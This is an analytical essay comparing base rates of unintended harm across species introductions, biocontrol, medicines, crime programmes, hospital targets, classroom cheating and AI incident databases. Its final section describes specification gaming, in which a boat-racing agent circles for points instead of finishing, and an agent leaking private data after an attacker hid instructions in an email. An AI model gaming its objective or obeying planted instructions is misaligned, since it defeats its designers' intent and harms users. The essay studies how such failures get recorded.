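One case in 1,014 is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0025% to 0.55%, or about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The interval is wide because the estimate rests on a single case. It accounts only for chance, so it would be too low if other harms had gone unnoticed.

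The method favoured a low count of harmful cases. The reviewers looked at populations that had persisted. They counted a case with no measurable side effects as positive if the move brought back a missing species. This is a reasonable way to judge benefits, but it does not show that anyone looked for harm. Most importantly, they excluded introductions made for other reasons. Revive & Restore's *A Focus On “Intended Consequences” To Drive Conservation Action* explains that cane toads, mongooses and Asian carp were commercial introductions and so do not count against conservation. Many of the remaining cases returned a species to places where it had lived before, which is very different from moving one across an ocean.

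Novak is the lead scientist of Revive & Restore, which promotes genetic rescue of endangered species and hopes to bring back extinct ones such as the mammoth. The organization presents the special issue as a "deliberate counterweight" to worries about unintended consequences. The ecologist David Strayer (2022) objected in *Comment* that the review overstated successes and played down risks. Novak, Phelan and Weber (2022) answered in *Response to Strayer (2022)* that he had not named any conservation translocation that harmed an ecosystem. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such harms are common and obvious, but if nobody looked for harms, a critic would have none to name.

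In 2022, the US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed letting managers establish experimental populations outside a species' historical range, and Revive & Restore cited the finding against commenters who feared unintended consequences. But the watercress darter was moved outside its known range. The relevant base rate for the new rule is the share of such moves that did harm. That share must be higher than one in 1,014 unless all the translocations were outside the species' known range.

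The same review gives a worse figure for biological control. Of 3,014 agents released worldwide, 42 (1.4%) damaged ecosystems, all of them first released before the 1980s. Heimpel and Cock (2017) counted "at least ten" introductions with harmful unintended consequences. In 2025, *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* cited them for "only ten cases" among more than 2,000 agents. This changed a minimum into an exact count, much as popular versions of the Borneo story dropped the word "partly".

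### Unintended outcomes in 36% of studies

Pearson, Clark and Hahn (2022) found a far higher rate in *Evaluating unintended consequences of intentional species introductions and eradications*. They reviewed 111 published case studies from around the world, covering biological control, the return of lost species, the eradication of invasive ones and similar actions. Researchers reported only the intended outcome in 51% of the cases, both intended and unintended outcomes in 26%, and only unintended ones in 10%. Unintended outcomes therefore occurred in 36% of cases, and some were serious while others were fairly innocuous.

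Pearson and colleagues also counted how many kinds of interaction each study had examined, such as whether the introduced species ate, competed with or sheltered others. Studies that examined more interactions reported unintended outcomes more often. This would happen even if every intervention were equally risky. If each interaction has an independent 10% chance of showing an unintended effect, a study of five interactions has a 41% chance of finding at least one. Researchers who notice something odd also have a reason to examine more interactions, which may explain part of the pattern.

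Direct effects, such as a predator eating the wrong prey, accounted for 68% of the unintended outcomes. Another 25% came from simple indirect effects and 7% from more complicated pathways. Long chains like the one in the Borneo story are therefore a small part of the record, although they are the hardest to detect.

### Why the rates differ

The main counts are as follows.

| Source | Cases | What counted | Share |
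|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | 1,014 species and subspecies moved for conservation | Loss of biodiversity | 0.1% |
| Suckling and Sforza | 512 weed agents | Reduced plant populations | 0.8% |
| Novak and colleagues | 3,014 biological control agents | Damage to ecosystems | 1.4% |
| Hinz and colleagues | 457 weed agents | Any attack on a native or useful plant | 13% |
| Pearson and colleagues | 111 published case studies | Any unintended outcome | 36% |

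Part of the difference comes from the definition of harm. Suckling and Sforza's data alone give 8.4% for any recorded damage, 0.8% for a reduced population and 0.2% for massive damage. A critic and a defender of biological control could quote figures from that paper that differ more than fortyfold.

The choice of cases matters just as much. For example, van Lenteren and Bueno (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, reviewed 1,087 species of insects and other invertebrates that people have tested or used against pests in Latin America and the Caribbean. They found one with serious side effects, the ladybird *Harmonia axyridis*. It eats many insects besides aphids, and native ladybirds declined after its arrival in at least four countries.

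One in 1,087 is again about 0.1%. But well over half of these species were native to the region. About 450 were foreign, and only about 200 of those are known to have established themselves, so the rate among established foreign species is 0.5%. The same review lists two foreign vertebrates, the cane toad, which arrived in the Caribbean around 1830, and the Indian mongoose, which was introduced in 1872 to eat rats in the sugar cane. Both helped to control pests but also did damage. The mongoose ate ground-nesting birds, reptiles and amphibians and became a carrier of rabies. The rate for foreign vertebrates is therefore two out of two, though two cases are far too few to generalize from. Messing and Wright, who study biological control in Hawaii, likewise report that vertebrates did more damage than insects and their relatives, and that agents with a broad diet did more than specialists.

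Pearson and colleagues drew on published studies, and ecologists may prefer to study interventions where they suspect an interesting effect. The 36% is therefore probably higher than the rate among all interventions.

Search effort is the hardest of the three to measure. New Zealand has the most thorough surveys. Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts* reports that eight of the 33 agents surveyed there, or 24%, attack non-target plants, compared with a world average of 13%. It attributes the difference mainly to New Zealand's greater search effort. Some of the difference may arise because the world average includes agents that never established themselves, while surveyors can only examine agents that are still alive. If 61% of agents establish, the world average for established agents is about 21%. With a sample of only 33, chance could account for the remaining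 difference.

### If observers missed nine harms in ten

The low rates for serious harm depend on someone noticing when a plant population shrinks, which Suckling and Sforza assumed would happen. Havens, Jolls and colleagues (2019), in *Risks and Rewards*, reviewed the same literature and called Suckling and Sforza's conclusion overstated, because most studies either lacked data or had designs that could not show an agent's effect on other plants.

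Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* quotes project leader Kayri Havens as saying that fewer than 3% of more than 425 papers both had an adequate design for detecting a decline in the target weed and found a measurable effect. The remaining papers may include well-designed studies that found no effect, so the figure does not show how many had poor designs. But if researchers seldom measure properly how a biocontrol agent affects the weed it was released to control, they are unlikely to measure its effects on surrounding plants any better.

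Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Havens and colleagues (2019)*, replied that all the harmful examples came from the first generation of programmes. They also objected to excluding studies without controls, because monitoring many sites for more than ten years can reveal an agent's effect on a weed even without a comparison site. This argument is sound for weeds, which agencies watch because they want them gone, but it is less reassuring about a rare native plant that nobody counts. The older programmes are also the only ones whose slow effects have had time to appear. Most of the research Hinz and colleagues cite on the thistle weevil's effect on native thistles was published around 2000 or later, some thirty years after the weevil's release.

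If observers detected only one in ten of the agents that reduced plant populations, the true rate would be about 8% rather than the observed 0.8%. About 40 of the 512 agents would have done serious harm, 36 of them unnoticed, and the confidence interval would run from 2% to 20%. If observers detected half, the true rate would be 1.6%.

Evidence from Hinz and colleagues suggests that one in ten is too pessimistic. They searched more thoroughly than Suckling and Sforza, using theses, unpublished reports and private correspondence. They found 60 agents that attacked other plants, compared with Suckling and Sforza's 43, even though their list was shorter. But they named only three that threatened whole populations, all of them among the four already known.

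The New Zealand surveys also help to estimate the rate, because they found only minimal to minor damage. If 8% of agents reduced plant populations, the chance of finding none that did so among 33 would be about 7%. At a true rate of 0.8%, it would be 77%. The result is therefore about eleven times as likely at the lower rate, provided that the surveys would have caught a serious decline and that New Zealand is typical. It may not be typical, because North America has many native relatives of its weeds, and three of the four agents known to have caused serious damage harmed native thistles there.

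The worst harms also don't necessarily come to light first. *Harms of introduced large herbivores outweigh benefits to native biodiversity*, a 2025 review of introduced grazing animals, tested whether researchers report strong effects before weak ones. It found no significant decline in the strength of harmful effects over time. For weed agents, a true rate of one to a few per cent seems most likely, and 8% is possible. The rate could approach 36% only if these agents were far more destructive than anyone has found.

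If each release has a 0.8% chance of reducing the population of another plant, a programme that releases 100 agents has a 54% chance of doing so at least once. An established insect is difficult or impossible to eradicate. Refusing to release an agent can also have irreversible consequences. When a foreign gall wasp began killing Hawaii's native wiliwili trees in 2005, biologists stored seeds in case the species died out. In 2008 Hawaii released a second foreign wasp, whose young eat the first, and the trees survived.

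## How often medicines, crime programmes and public targets backfired

Weed-control agents appear to have done serious damage in one to a few per cent of cases, but people cannot steer agents such as insects towards a numerical target after releasing them. The case against verified AI depends more on interventions that people steered by a measured result. Medicines are closer to this kind, because a company has to show that its product meets set criteria before selling it. Crime programmes have a measurable aim, and English hospitals and Chicago schools had explicit numerical targets, with penalties for missing them.

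### Medicines that passed their trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally approves a new medicine on the basis of at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. The company sets out in advance who may take part, the dose, the length of treatment and which outcomes count as success. Approval therefore shows only that the medicine worked, and was acceptably safe, in patients of that kind over that period. A trial gives weaker assurance than a proof, but it can reveal harms that nobody predicted, because doctors record whatever illnesses occur.

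Even so, trials miss many side effects. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that most pivotal trials, on which approval mainly depends, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a medicine causes liver failure in one person in 10,000, the chance that none of 1,000 patients gets it is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. If ten million people later take the medicine, about 1,000 will get liver failure.

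Small trials can also miss an increase in a common illness. If a medicine raises the risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%, a trial with 500 patients on the medicine and 500 on a placebo should produce seven or eight heart attacks in the medicine group and five in the placebo group. Chance could easily explain that difference. A six-month trial also cannot show a harm that takes two years to develop.

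In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, additions to boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and FDA safety communications, which alert the public to a risk. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, they found 123 such events, affecting 71 medicines, or 32%. The median time from approval to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years, far longer than a typical trial.

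Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, affecting 1.4% of the medicines (95% confidence interval about 0.3% to 3.9%). Neither the 32% nor the 1.4% is the share of medicines that did more harm than good. Doctors can go on prescribing a medicine with a boxed warning to patients who are likely to benefit, and some warnings turn out to be false alarms. In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning about psychiatric reactions on varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, and removed the warning in 2016 after a large trial found no significant increase in such reactions. But a medicine that stays on sale can injure many more people than one that its maker withdraws early.

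As with weed agents, the rate depends heavily on the definition of harm. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers medicines for rare diseases that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2018. The FDA or the makers changed the label of 69% of them for safety reasons, but only 14.5% had a serious event. Most of those events strengthened a boxed warning that the medicine already carried. Eight medicines, or about 4%, received their first boxed warning after approval, and none left the market permanently for safety reasons.

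A more recent count gives similar figures. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer medicines that the FDA approved through a faster route, called accelerated approval, between 2011 and 2020. Again, 69% had some safety action, usually a new warning on the label. Six (11.5%) received a new boxed warning and two (3.8%) left the market for safety reasons. Accelerated approval often rests on fewer and shorter trials, so these medicines were tested less thoroughly than most before approval.

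Withdrawals are easier to compare between countries, but they are too rare to measure precisely. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 22 of 528 medicines approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 (4.2%) later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons. The Canadian rate is higher than Downing and colleagues' 1.4%, perhaps partly because the medicines had been on sale longer, some of them since 1990. An older American estimate, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, put the chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal at 20% over 25 years.

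Medicines also provide direct evidence about detection. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compares how regulators in France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom treated the same 185 medicines. At least one country had a safety communication or a withdrawal for 53 of them (29%). The French regulator issued communications on 50 of the medicines and the Spanish regulator on 21. The Spanish records alone would have given a rate of 11%. Unless many of the medicines were not on sale in Spain, the gap reflects differences between the regulators.

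Many of these harms were not surprises. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* reports that new boxed warnings about specific risks appeared at a rate of 3.4% a year in this large class of biological medicines. Only five of the 19 warnings concerned a risk that the label had not already mentioned, a rate of 0.9% a year. Some of the earlier mentions may have been added after approval, but most of the boxed warnings were about a known risk that proved more serious than expected. A count of safety events therefore overstates how often medicines did harm in ways nobody had thought of.

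### Crime prevention programmes

In 2014 two criminologists counted harmful results among crime prevention programmes. They used 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, an international research network whose reviewers try to find every rigorous study of a type of programme, published or not. The reviews covered 574 studies of programmes for individuals, such as boot camps, drug courts and mentoring. The studies yielded 645 effect sizes, most of which compared the later offending of people in a programme with that of a control group.

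The criminologists counted a result as harmful if people in the programme did significantly worse than the controls at the latest follow-up. By this definition, 22 of the 645 results (3.4%) were harmful, 61% showed no significant effect, and about 36% were beneficial. Each harmful result came from a different study, so 3.8% of the studies had one.

This count covers only perverse effects, in which programmes meant to reduce crime increased it. It leaves out other harms, so a boot camp that cut reoffending but left its inmates with lasting injuries would count as a success. The rate is therefore not directly comparable with the ecological ones.

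Chance could account for much of the 3.4%. At the usual 5% level of significance, a programme with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking harmful. If none of the programmes had any effect, about 16 of the 645 results would look harmful. If the 36% that appeared beneficial really were, and the rest had no effect, about ten of the other 413 would still look harmful. But chance also hides harm, because a small study will usually miss a modest increase in offending.

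Comparing types of programme helps to separate real harm from chance. Boot camps and drug courts each accounted for five of the 22 harmful results. There were 154 studies of drug courts, so chance would produce about four harmful results even if the courts had no effect, and the review found that they reduced reoffending on average. There were only 32 studies of boot camps, so if the camps had no effect, chance would produce five or more harmful results only about once in 900 times. The result is less surprising given that boot camps stood out among 15 types of programme, but some of the camps probably did increase crime.

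Scared Straight programmes had the highest rate of harmful results, two in seven studies. They took teenagers into prisons, where violent inmates confronted them with the realities of prison life. In each of the other five studies, the teenagers who had visited a prison also did worse than the controls, but the difference was not significant. If the visits had no effect, all seven studies would lean towards harm only once in 128 times. The reviewers combined the seven and found that the programmes were harmful overall. An evaluator of the New Jersey programme suggested that some teenagers had taken the visit as a challenge to prove they weren't scared.

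Scared Straight is much better evidence of a perverse effect than the Delhi cobra story, because researchers measured the outcome, had a comparison group and repeated the test in several places. Counting significant results one by one can understate harm, since the 3.4% includes only two of the seven Scared Straight studies.

Fifteen of the 22 harmful studies were unpublished dissertations or government reports, so someone who read only the journals would have found seven. The reviewers searched for unpublished work, but they cannot have found all of it, and programmes that nobody evaluated are missing. A writer compiling a catalogue would probably have started with the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, one of the best-known examples of a harmful prevention programme, but it is absent here because none of the 15 reviews included it.

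The count also leaves out programmes that focus on places, such as extra police patrols on high-crime streets. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024), which examines 17 systematic reviews, concludes that these programmes do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas, a side effect that critics often expect and that researchers knew to look for.

### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

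Medicines and crime programmes have measurable aims, but few involve managers trying to move a published number towards a fixed level. Managers in England's National Health Service (NHS) did this under star ratings, which the government published from 2001 for hospitals, ambulance services and other NHS organizations. The ratings were based largely on whether organizations met numerical targets, and managers who missed the targets risked dismissal. Critics called the system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet planning.

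Reported waiting times improved quickly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites figures showing that 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department in 2002, and only 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for planned admission to hospital. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

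Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found signs that a third of the services had altered their records: far too many response times fell just under eight minutes and too few just over. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were sure they could treat them within four hours of letting them in. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital trusts found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists.

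Much of this resembles the Hanoi rat tails, where people produced the number without the intended result. One case fits the pattern of an omitted variable better. A major hospital saw its new eye patients on time, as its target required, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and a parliamentary committee thought this figure was probably an underestimate.

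Bevan and Hood say that 7% to 33% of organizations engaged in gaming in the studies they quote. This is sometimes the closest critics of targets can get to a rate, but the range covers different kinds of organization and cheating. Nobody audited the figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood say they cannot accurately estimate how common gaming was. They suspect that ministers did not much want to find out. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients said so in a survey. Patients may misremember how long they waited, though a gap of 19 percentage points is large.

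In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues looked for side effects of England's waiting-time targets without knowing whether they would find any, which compilers of catalogues rarely do. They compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the targets. For each outcome, they subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England. By this measure, the targets shortened the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days.

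They then checked the obvious things hospitals might have sacrificed to achieve this. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, while emergency admissions and lengths of stay did not change significantly. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and among heart attack patients it fell by 2.1 points. Propper and colleagues found that hospitals had removed or suspended some patients from their waiting lists, but judged from the quality measures that this had not harmed patients' health.

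Their study is good evidence against widespread, severe damage to the things they measured. It is weaker evidence that the targets saved lives, because it compares only two countries, and another English reform in those years could have lowered death rates. It also could not have detected the 25 patients who lost their sight, because mortality figures do not record blindness. Trends for very urgent cases in England and Scotland had diverged before the targets, so Propper and colleagues could not tell whether the targets made these patients wait longer.

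*Space, place and (waiting) time* argues that hospitals treated the people who had waited longest ahead of others with more urgent needs, and that overall activity barely increased. The claim about activity is compatible with the 11% relative increase that Propper and colleagues found, because much of that increase came from a fall in planned admissions in Scotland. Planned admissions in England levelled off before rising towards the end of the period. The two accounts conflict over the order of treatment, as Propper and colleagues found no clear evidence of reshuffling.

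Elkomy and Cookson later compared 161 English trusts and found mixed results. According to *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, a summary from OHE, the research organization that Cookson was about to lead, trusts with shorter waits had more patients return to hospital within 28 days. This may mean that they sent some people home too early. But patients at these trusts also reported larger improvements in their health. Neither association proves that the waiting times were the cause.

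### The four-hour target and mortality

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) found in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that the four-hour target for emergency departments had a large benefit. Many patients left just before the limit, which produced a spike in the distribution of waiting times. They estimated the smooth distribution that would have occurred without the target, and used the difference to work out how the target had changed treatment. The target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and mortality fell by 14%.

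Staff who falsified departure times could have produced some of the spike, but false records would not have kept patients alive. The finding also fits a study of more than five million English patients, reported in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. The study found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. This is only an association, and crowded hospitals may have had other problems too.

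The target measured hours, not deaths, so the lower mortality was a side effect, of the welcome kind Hirschman thought people overlook. But each extra patient admitted takes up a bed that someone else may need, and a full assessment of the target would have to include those people.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. New Zealand introduced a six-hour target for emergency departments in 2009, and *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined gaming at four case-study sites. Researchers can learn how staff game a target from four sites, but cannot estimate how common gaming is nationally from so few.

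### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

The best estimate of how often people cheat on a target comes from schools. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the answers that every Chicago pupil in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standard multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000 for classes in which a teacher or administrator had probably changed or supplied answers.

They used two kinds of evidence. Cheating should make a class's scores jump one year and then stall or fall the next, because the pupils have not learned anything. To measure this, Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against those of other classes on a scale from 0 to 1, and computed

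(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

An average class, ranked 0.5 in both years, scores 0.5. A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores about 1.7, close to the maximum of 2. The other evidence was suspicious patterns in the answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or pupils who got the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

Honest classes can show suspicious scores or suspicious answers by accident, but the two are almost unrelated in those classes. If 5% of classes had suspicious scores and 5% had suspicious answers, only about 0.25% should have both by coincidence. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, which they estimated occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The Chicago school system then let them retest some classes under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected and held up in the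 others.

The true rate of cheating was probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt altered answers to test their method, it missed many moderate cases, and it could not detect subtler cheating such as giving pupils extra time. The figure also depends on the method used, since the Chicago Reporter reported an earlier estimate of about 2% for 1993 to 1999 by the same researchers. That earlier work attributed no more than 10% of the city's gains in test scores to cheating.

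When the school system attached more serious consequences to low scores after 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the rest. This supports the idea that stronger optimization brings more distortion, at least among people close to missing the target. Even then, the method detected no sign of cheating in the great majority of classrooms.

As with the altered ambulance times, the 4% to 5% figure measures how often people faked meeting a target. It leaves out harm caused by actually meeting one, such as neglect of subjects that are not on the test. Jacob and Levitt mention earlier research that documented such neglect.

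### The American sulphur dioxide programme

In 1990 Congress passed a law to reduce acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations reacts in the air. The law set a target of cutting annual emissions by 10 million tons from the 1980 level. Each power station received permits to emit a certain number of tons and could sell any it did not need to stations that emitted more, so the cuts happened where they were cheapest.

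The sulphur dioxide trading programme met its target. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that emissions reached the long-term limit of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million by 2010. But forests and lakes recovered much more slowly than people had hoped, so the ecological benefits were small. Most of the benefit came from reducing fine particles, which form from sulphur dioxide and damage people's health when inhaled. The designers had not counted on this benefit, and the evidence for it grew quickly in the decade after the law passed.

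Schmalensee and Stavins put the annual benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion and the annual costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Better health accounts for more than 95% of the benefits. Some analysts in 1990 had expected benefits roughly equal to costs. The largest effect they left out, better health, was a benefit far larger than the one the law was written to achieve. These estimates depend on the dollar value economists assign to a life saved, but the conclusion would hold at a much lower value. Sulphate particles also reflect sunlight, so removing them warms the climate slightly, a harm that a full account would have to subtract.

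An earlier rule for the same industry had the opposite result. In the 1970s, the government limited sulphur dioxide in the air near power stations. The companies met the limits by building more than 400 tall chimneys, which cleaned the local air but sent the gas high enough to come down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away. Schmalensee and Stavins say that these chimneys were largely responsible for acid rain.

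Both cases involved the same pollutant, an explicit target that companies met, and a large effect that the target did not cover. That effect was harmful in one case and beneficial in the other. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that knowing a target omits something important is not enough to predict whether the omission will do harm.

### No base rate for optimized interventions as a class

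No known study gives a base rate of serious side effects for optimized interventions in general. The main obstacle is counting how many interventions there have been. Medicines have to be registered before sale, but no government keeps a complete list of its bounties, quotas and performance targets, and companies seldom publish theirs. A researcher could make a partial count using the performance targets that the British Treasury attached to each department's funding from 1998, looking for damage outside each target as Propper and colleagues did for waiting times.

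The existing rates also can't be averaged into a substitute. The highest ones include any new warning on a label, and the figures for hospitals and schools measure cheating. The crime figure covers many programmes that never achieved their aim, whereas the argument about verified AI concerns systems that do achieve theirs. For interventions that met an explicit target, there are careful studies of single cases, some of which found more benefit than harm. The counts are below.

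| Population | What counted as harm | Rate | Closeness to a system that met an explicit target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 new US medicines, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32% | Moderate: all had passed set trials |
| The same 222 medicines | Withdrawal for safety reasons | 1.4% | Moderate |
| 528 new Canadian medicines, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal, mostly for safety reasons | 4.2% | Moderate |
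| 52 US cancer medicines with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | Any safety action, including new label warnings | 69% | Moderate, but after a weaker check |
| 645 results from 574 studies of crime programmes | Significantly worse results than the control group | 3.4% | Low: most showed no effect on crime |
| 41 English hospital trusts, 2002 | Deliberate misreporting of waiting lists | 7% | Explicit target, but falsely met |
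| English ambulance services | Signs of altered response times | About 33% | Explicit target, but falsely met |
| Chicago classrooms, 1993–2000 | Cheating by teachers or administrators | At least 4–5% a year | Explicit target, but falsely met |
| US sulphur dioxide programme | Large harm outside the target | One case, no rate | High: target met and exceeded |

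## Catalogues of AI failures and what they leave out

No complete list of optimized interventions exists, but AI researchers have tried to record failures systematically. Three public databases collect harms from AI systems in use. A fourth collection, by the researcher Victoria Krakovna, lists systems that met their stated objective in ways their designers did not want. All four include only failures, so none of them alone can show how often failures occur. Other researchers have tried to estimate rates by comparing incidents with usage and by counting how often models cheat on tests.

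### How a case enters each collection

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide whether to publish it. Their current rules, in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), require a specific event that caused harm or nearly did. They also exclude cases where the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. It counts as a near miss if a nearby worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The database therefore leaves out most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked.

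The editors record what sources allege without judging whether it is true, and one clear public source is enough for an entry. An incident can therefore enter the database without independent confirmation, a measurement of the harm or evidence of its cause. These are three of the four things needed to tell a documented case from a legend.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository works in a similar way. According to Agarwal and Nene's *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), anyone can submit a case, and reviewers check it before publication. The repository also accepts controversies in which nobody was clearly harmed. One entry, for example, reports that Adobe trained its image generator on competitors' images. In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database (AIID) had 657.

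The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its catalogue automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups reports of the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The steps it describes do not include a human editor. The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards this identifies each day, around 10 and 30.

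By mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). Since both rely mainly on news reports, the sixfold difference in incidents comes more from how they collect cases than from how often AI causes harm.

Krakovna, who works at Google DeepMind, began her list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, in 2018. She drew on research papers and earlier collections, and readers can suggest additions through an online form. In one well-known entry, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding it for points. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

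Entries in catalogues of AI failures are usually much better documented than the Delhi cobras, because the people who built the system reported the exploit themselves. But the catalogues leave out systems that worked as intended, such as a boat that finishes its race. The case of the boat-racing game CoastRunners resembles the Hanoi rat bounty more than the cane toads, because the designers chose a poor measure of winning and the boat damaged nothing they had left out of their model.

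### Six filters between a harm and its record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and must recognize it as an AI failure. A record must be made and survive. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. The first two filters together correspond to the detection probability.

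Small differences at each filter compound into a large one. If a harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, about 53% of cases will reach the database. If the chance is 50%, only 1.6% will. Two equally common harms could differ 34-fold in the number of entries.

Mengesha and colleagues give two examples. A catalogue is likely to include a fatal collision that involves an autonomous vehicle and is investigated by a regulator. It is unlikely to include a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

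Catalogues of AI failures can miss harms that are hard to detect. Everyone at the scene of a crash can see it, but a pattern in loan refusals is visible only to someone who compares many applicants. Slow harms to one person can be just as hard to see. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 316 of 1,331 reported incidents involving children as sexualization, often through faked images, and 79 as addiction or compulsive use. They warn that this ranking reflects what gets reported, because dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and rarely produces a single event for a journalist to cover.

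After a self-driving car crashes, investigators can examine its driving system, but a person refused a loan by an AI system may blame a bank clerk or their own finances. Even when everyone knows an AI system was involved, the cause may remain unclear. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that public databases usually lack the records needed to explain why an AI agent did something harmful, such as its activity log and written reasoning. For example, an agent may have leaked private data because it misunderstood a request or because an attacker hid instructions in an email, and a newspaper report often doesn't include enough information to tell which.

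Some AI failures leave fewer records than others. A fatal crash leaves police and regulatory files, but a lender whose model refuses loans based on postcodes may have no document showing the link, and it may replace the model before anyone asks for evidence.

Companies have little reason to publicize their own failures, though a regulator may publish its findings. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked 1,901 incidents against the filings that American securities law requires from the companies involved. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in those filings. The researchers looked only at securities filings, so companies may have admitted other incidents elsewhere, for example in blog posts. All 1,901 incidents were already public, so the figure does not show how many incidents companies kept secret. The European Union's AI Act requires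 providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, note that students and employees often conceal unauthorized use of AI, so databases probably contain few of these cases even if they are common.

The AIID depends on a small group of volunteers. By 2026, 123 named people had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of them sent in articles they had happened to read. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had reported about half of all its incidents by 2024. *The Guardian* was the most frequent source of its reports. The OECD monitor covers far more outlets, but it too can only find harms that journalists have written about.

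A death in a collision fits every definition of an AI incident. The AIAAIC repository defines an incident partly as something "sudden", and the credit model's effects were not sudden. Li and colleagues give the loss of human creativity and critical thinking as another example of a harm that has no single event to record.

All three databases will probably include the crash and omit the credit model. Other cases fall between these extremes. A biased algorithm, for instance, enters the public record if people sue over it, but they can sue only if they find out about the bias and can afford a lawyer. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers more generally that the absence of records is not evidence that a country or sector has had no incidents.

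### What one entry stands for

A harm that passes all six filters can still produce more than one entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, only four individual cases remained, one from 2024 and three from 2025.

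Duplicates arise partly because the monitor collects articles about an event for only four days. If a lawsuit or a long investigative article comes out months later, the software will probably record it as a new incident. The AIID's editors attach later reports to the original entry, but one entry can cover a huge number of people. The AIID had 12 matches for 2025, and a language model estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

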